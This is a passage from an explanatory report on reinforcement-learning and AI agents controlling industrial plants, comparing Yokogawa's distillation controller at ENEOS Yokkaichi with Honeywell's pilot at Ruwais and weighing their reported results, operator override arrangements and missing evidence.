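The best-documented live example in a chemical plant is a reinforcement-learning controller from Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems. It runs a distillation column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, at ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. According to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa, operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and make the most of waste heat. The controller now sets both valves itself, which gives it more authority than Alhazmi's language models.

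ENEOS gave the agent this authority in stages. Engineers trained it on a simulator and checked its behavior, then operators spent six months reviewing its recommendations and entering by hand the ones they accepted. In January and February 2022, the agent ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover. Control Global reports that it has been in use for more than four years.

The main measured result is a 40% cut in steam use compared with manual control. Yokogawa (2023) explains in a footnote that the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the plant's total steam use fell by less. ENEOS also didn't alternate between the controller and manual control day by day, as the researchers did in the cooling trials, so other changes could have contributed. Yokogawa adds that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown.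 But Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an interview with the plant's staff, reports that a new and more stable version started up after a shutdown in April 2022. Both accounts can be true if they refer to different shutdowns, but the interview suggests that the controller needs more maintenance than the first account implies.

Operators can stop the controller at any time and return to conventional operation, and the plant's alarms and interlocks stay active. But according to the interview, operators phoned a colleague several times during the 35 days to ask whether it was OK to stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Nobody took over, and the column ran well, but at times operators wanted to take over and weren't sure they were allowed to. The absence of takeovers would be better evidence of their trust if they had had clear permission to stop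 the controller.

Conventional operation of these two valves used to mean manual operation. After four years, some operators may have little recent practice operating them by hand, and neither account mentions drills.

The 35-day test replaced about 3,360 rounds of manual work, at one adjustment every 15 minutes, but ENEOS and Yokogawa do not report operators' total workload. Staff hope to narrow the variation in level from 5% to about 2% and expect this to reduce the workload further, so the column evidently still needs some attention.

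Yokogawa has since installed several such agents at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* reports initial reductions of 10–15% in steam and amine use (amine is the chemical that removes acid gases) and about 5% in power use. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

### Honeywell's pilot at Ruwais

Honeywell and the petrochemical company Borouge have disclosed much less about their pilot in Ruwais. *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026), the January announcement, lists up to 20% more efficiency, 20% less downtime and up to 15% lower operating costs as potential gains. These figures are projections from the pilot, not results the plant has achieved.

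Ford (2026) writes for Honeywell in *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* that an agent at Ruwais found and corrected abnormal situations "with minimal operator oversight". Ford doesn't say how many situations there were, what the agent changed or whether it ever made one worse. Alhazmi's results make the last omission important, because an agent that acts on harmless disturbances could report many successful corrections of problems that would have gone away by themselves.

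Honeywell gives more concrete figures for early warning, reporting in its June 2026 press release that the product predicted alarm incidents an average of five to ten minutes ahead in several pilots. Ford reports up to ten minutes at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. Even five minutes could matter. The tank operator who noticed a failure only at the 88 °C alarm needed 18 minutes and had 14. A warning five minutes before the alarm would cut the time needed to 13 minutes. However, Honeywell doesn't report how many warnings were false or how many incidents came without a warning.

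| | Yokogawa at Yokkaichi | Honeywell at Ruwais |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | 840 hours without a manual takeover; about 40% less steam than under manual control | No plant results published; the warning times come from several pilots |
| Projected | Variation in level of about 2% | Gains in efficiency, downtime and cost |
| Override | Operators can stop the controller | Not described |
| Exits | None in the 35-day test; no later count | Not reported |
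| Operator workload | Routine manual adjustments ended; no overall measurement | No measurement |

Ford argues that companies need explicit rules for what an AI system may recommend, what it may carry out and when people take precedence. Borouge and Honeywell could help by publishing the rules they used at Ruwais. Such rules matter more because Honeywell expects its platform to increase each operator's responsibilities. An operator who now supervises two units might then supervise four, and would know less about each unit's recent behavior when an agent handed it back.
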